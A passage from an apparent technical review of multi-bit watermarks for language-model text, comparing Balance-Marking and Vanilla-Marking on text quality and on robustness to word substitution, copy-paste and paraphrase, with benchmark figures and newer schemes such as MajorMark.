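According to *StealthInk* (2025), a paper on a rival watermark, the scheme of Qu and colleagues needs a strong bias that distorts the text. The paper attributes this to overlaps between shifted versions of a single word list, but the scheme's published algorithm draws a new list for every value. Still, a bias of δ = 6 is certainly strong. Janas and colleagues found that it raised the median perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B's texts from 4.22 to 9.58.

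Qu and colleagues used the same model, prompt source and bias when they asked 25 people to rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked texts. The average ratings were nearly equal, at 3.84 out of 5 for marked texts and 3.82 for unmarked ones. Janas and colleagues had another language model judge which of two texts seemed more like a genuine review or social media post, and it chose the marked one slightly more often. This comparison isolates the effect of marking less well, because random sampling produced the unmarked texts but not the marked ones. Janas and colleagues also found marked texts less repetitive, and suggest that the bias steers the model away from its most predictable phrases.

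If perplexity can double without lowering readers' ratings, the gap between 3.2 and 3.5 in the proxy tests may be too small for them to notice. Balance-Marking recovers more messages at a given perplexity, but finding out whether its texts read better would require a reader study comparing it with Vanilla-Marking at equal success rates.

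## Does the message survive editing and paraphrasing?

People often change a model's text before anyone tries to trace it. They replace words, paste passages into their own documents, or ask another model to rephrase everything. Wang and colleagues tested word substitution and pasting into human-written text, but not paraphrasing, which changes many words at once and often their order.

Both tests used ten tokens per bit. The group left out the denser setting of five tokens per bit because neither Balance-Marking nor Vanilla-Marking could withstand the changes at that density.

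### Replacing words

To test substitution, Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa-Large, a language model that predicts missing words, to swap single tokens for alternatives it rated about as likely. The swaps raised perplexity by only about 0.1. With 5% of the tokens replaced, or ten in a text of 200, Balance-Marking recovered more messages than Vanilla-Marking at equal perplexity. At 10%, both methods did worse and Balance-Marking's lead shrank. The paper gives these results as curves, without exact rates.

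The 5% and 10% are upper limits. The program stopped once it had made three times as many attempts as the target number of swaps, so some texts may have had fewer changes. But the successful swaps probably damaged the message more than the same number of random ones would have. RoBERTa finds an equally likely alternative mainly where several words fit, and those positions carry most of the message.

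### Why the lead shrinks

A Vanilla-Marking list depends only on the message and the previous token. Balance-Marking also uses the proxy model's probabilities, which depend on the previous ten tokens. One replaced token can therefore change the lists at the next ten positions, instead of only the next one. Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason substitution hurts Balance-Marking more than Vanilla-Marking.

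If edits fall independently of each other, all ten tokens stay intact with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, when 5% of tokens change, and 0.90^10, or about 35%, when 10% change. The single token that Vanilla-Marking relies on stays intact 95% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second.

These figures overstate the damage, because a disturbed list is usually still similar to the original. The random order of the vocabulary depends only on the message and the last token. The other nine tokens affect only the proxy's probabilities, which determine when the program stops adding tokens to the list.

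| What happens to the list at a given position | 5% replaced | 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| All ten previous tokens intact: same list | 60% | 35% |
| Last token intact, an earlier one changed: same order, cut-off may move | 35% | 55% |
| Last token changed: new order | 5% | 10% |

Suppose a text begins "The water was", the random order is "warm, clear, deep, cold", and the first three words have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The sum passes 0.5 at "deep", so the list holds "warm", "clear" and "deep". If an edit a few words earlier leads the proxy to give "clear" a probability of 0.25, the sum reaches 0.55 at "clear", and "deep" drops off the list. The decoder still counts a hit for the true message if the model wrote "warm" or "clear", but loses the hit if it wrote "deep".

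A shorter window would limit the damage. With five tokens instead of ten, the window would stay intact 77% of the time at 5% substitution and 59% at 10%. But very short windows weakened the mark in unedited text, because the proxy's predictions became less accurate. Wang and colleagues chose ten tokens by comparing success rates, perplexity and running time, and did not report how well the mark survives edits at other window lengths.

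### Finding a marked passage in a longer document

In the copy-paste test, the group inserted 200 marked tokens into 1,000 tokens of human-written text. The decoder isn't given the starting point of the marked passage, so it uses a sliding window to check each stretch of the document for a message. Balance-Marking again did better than Vanilla-Marking at equal perplexity.

A calculation with random half-vocabulary lists shows why the window matters. Suppose 160 of the 200 marked tokens are hits, about the average that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found for their zero-bit scheme with δ at 2. The 1,000 human tokens add about 500 hits by chance, for a total of about 660. The highest-scoring of roughly a million wrong messages would typically have about 684 hits over the whole document, so the decoder would return a wrong message. In a window that covers exactly the marked passage, the true message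 has 160 hits and the best wrong one has about 134.

Most windows contain only human text, but the decoder finds a best message in those too. To reject them, Wang and colleagues again used the 99.999% threshold, which requires a lead of about 12 hits over the runner-up. The decoder tests every window, so a longer document is more likely to produce such a lead by chance, but no human text passed in their tests.

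The threshold also makes the decoder discard some messages it has read correctly. If the best wrong message has 134 hits, the true message needs about 146 to be accepted. If the true message has only 140, the decoder classifies the text as human-written, although it would have returned the right message without the threshold. A provider that wants to avoid accusing the wrong customer would probably accept this loss. One that mainly wants to find as much of its own text as possible might prefer a lower threshold and check the results by other means.

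### How much editing can a message take?

The same numbers give a rough idea of how the signal of a 20-bit message weakens with heavier editing. Each hit depends on a token and its predecessor, so under Vanilla-Marking a position keeps its signal only if both are intact. If either has changed, the token is on the list half the time by chance. The table below starts from 160 hits in 200 tokens and assumes random, independent replacements. A zero-bit detector with a false alarm rate of 1% needs 117 hits, while the true message needs more than about 134 to outscore the other candidate messages and about 146 to pass the 99.999% threshold.

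| Tokens replaced | Expected hits | Zero-bit mark detected? | Message readable? | Message accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 160 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5% | 154 | yes | yes | yes |
| 10% | 149 | yes | yes | barely |
| 20% | 138 | yes | barely | no |
| 40% | 122 | barely | no | no |

These are averages, and individual texts will vary by several hits in either direction. Longer texts and texts with a stronger bias can withstand more editing. Whatever the exact numbers, editing destroys the message before it makes the watermark undetectable. A provider that needs to know at least whether a heavily edited text is watermarked therefore has a reason to test for the watermark separately from the message.

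Real paraphrasing may do more damage than the last row shows, because it also reorders words. Two neighbouring words may end up in different sentences, which breaks the pair even though both words are still in the text. For Balance-Marking, reordering also changes the ten-token windows around each moved word.

### An independent benchmark

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the only outside test of CTWL under paraphrase discussed here. It uses WaterPark, a platform the team built to compare watermarks under a common set of attacks. The study focuses on zero-bit schemes but covers CTWL in an appendix. It measures how often the detector recognises marked text when allowed to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. This differs from the match rate, since a text can be recognised as watermarked and still yield the wrong message.

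On unedited text, CTWL worked well with OPT-1.3B, both for continuing web text and for answering questions. With a chat version of Llama 3, its detection rate was extremely low for web text, and it failed completely on questions. Liang and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's greater certainty about the next word. Llama 3's perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was about 6.15, compared with 12.43 for OPT. Question answering adds to the difficulty because answers often need particular technical terms and fixed expressions.

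Editing also made CTWL's watermark much harder to detect. Pasting marked passages into human text brought the detection rate close to zero, and paraphrase, translation, typing errors, swapped words and even a change to lower case reduced it sharply. Liang and colleagues conclude that CTWL is more vulnerable than the zero-bit schemes they tested.

### Which version did they test?

It is unclear whether these results are for Balance-Marking or Vanilla-Marking. The benchmark's table of settings lists CTWL's "message strategy" as "vanilla", which suggests Vanilla-Marking. But the same table gives CTWL a window of ten tokens, which is the number that Balance-Marking passes to its proxy model, while Vanilla-Marking uses only one previous token. A second table classifies CTWL's detection as based on a model. Liang and colleagues normally use this label for detectors trained to recognise marked text,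 which neither method has, but the label could refer to Balance-Marking's proxy model.

These details fit Balance-Marking better overall, although they don't explain the word "vanilla". The name CTWL doesn't establish which method the group tested either, since later papers often use it for the version with a proxy model. The benchmark therefore can't show which of the two methods is more robust. If the group tested Balance-Marking, then filling the lists by probability was not enough to make the mark work on Llama 3. If they tested Vanilla-Marking, Balance-Marking could have done somewhat better, but it would still have had few uncertain positions for the message.

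The settings may also have contributed to the failure. The benchmark used a δ of 1.5 for CTWL, which multiplied the odds of green tokens by about 4.5, and a δ of 2 for the zero-bit scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which multiplied them by about 7.4. The zero-bit scheme also used green lists with a quarter of the vocabulary instead of half, so a hit was less likely to happen by chance and counted as stronger evidence.

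### The zero-bit scheme under the same attacks

Liang and colleagues published exact figures for the zero-bit scheme, which help show how much of the damage is specific to CTWL. The table gives the scheme's detection rates for OPT and Llama 3 on web text, and for Qwen2.5-14B, a newer and larger model, on summaries of research papers. Dipper, a model built for rewriting text, produced the paraphrases at a milder and a stronger setting.

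| Change to the text | OPT-1.3B | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Synonyms | 99.6% | 81.8% | 88.7% |
| Typing errors | 78.8% | 34.0% | 22.2% |
| Milder paraphrase | 95.2% | 53.6% | 66.7% |
| Stronger paraphrase | 85.8% | 33.4% | 48.5% |
| Translation into French and back | 65.2% | 19.6% | 22.2% |
| Marked text is 75% of the document, in three passages | 83.6% | 34.8% | 83.3% |
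| Marked text is 10% of the document, in one passage | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The zero-bit scheme did almost as badly as possible in the hardest copy-paste test, so CTWL's near-zero rates for pasted text don't show a weakness specific to multi-bit marks. When a detector scores a whole document at once, the unmarked text dilutes the signal. If only a tenth of a 200-token text carries the mark, a z-score of 8.4 falls to about 0.8, far below the 2.3 needed for a false alarm rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues used a sliding window to prevent this, but it can't help much if the marked passage is too short to carry the message.

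The methods differ more clearly on unedited text. On Llama 3, the detector recognised nearly 90% of texts with the zero-bit mark, whereas CTWL almost failed. For edited text, much depends on the model. After translation, the zero-bit mark was detectable in about two thirds of texts from OPT but only about a fifth of those from the two newer models. Wang and colleagues ran their substitution and copy-paste tests on OPT-1.3B, so their results probably overstate how well their watermark would survive in text from a current assistant.

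The benchmark also supports the idea that a mark is fragile when it depends on neighbouring words. It includes a zero-bit scheme that uses one fixed green list for every position, so an edit can't change the list for any other word. After the stronger paraphrase, this scheme's detection rate was 91.6% on OPT, 63.3% on Llama 3 and 87.7% on Qwen, higher than the rate for the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues on all three models. Balance-Marking can't use a fixed list without losing its main advantage, because the proxy needs the context to predict which words would fit.

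In all these tests, the person changing the text cannot consult the detector. This is realistic for a provider that keeps its decoder private. But under the open protocol that Wang and colleagues propose, anyone could check whether a message was still readable, so the benchmark's figures may overstate how well messages would survive there.

### Newer approaches

Later research has tried to get more evidence out of each surviving token. Liang and colleagues tested a detector for the zero-bit scheme that gives more weight to tokens from uncertain positions, where the bias had a real chance of affecting the choice. On Qwen, this raised the detection rate from 22.2% to 47.2% for texts with typing errors, and from 22.2% to 45.9% for translated texts. The method changes only how the detector adds up the evidence, so the marked texts can stay as they are.

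*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) applies a similar principle to longer messages. Several signals compete to determine which token the model writes, and the strength of the mark varies with the model's uncertainty. The decoder weights each token by how reliable its evidence is, so predictable words have less influence. Balance-Marking's decoder counts all hits equally, so a weighted count could be a useful addition.

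*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, MajorMark. It divides the vocabulary into as many groups as the message has bits, and checks whether the message has more ones or more zeros. The green list consists of all the groups whose bit has the majority value. For the message 110111, five of the six groups are green. The list always holds at least half the vocabulary, and about 59% on average for random 20-bit messages. This gives the language model more words to choose from without a proxy model.

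The MajorMark decoder reads the message by counting the tokens in each group and separating the groups with high counts from those with low counts. It needs only two passes through the text, one for each possible majority value. The division into groups depends on the previous two tokens, while Balance-Marking relies on the previous ten. If 10% of tokens were replaced at random, MajorMark's two would both stay intact 81% of the time, compared with 35% for Balance-Marking's ten. MajorMark is therefore less exposed to edits, but it also needs enough tokens in every group, and a 200-token text with a 20-bit message has only about ten per group.
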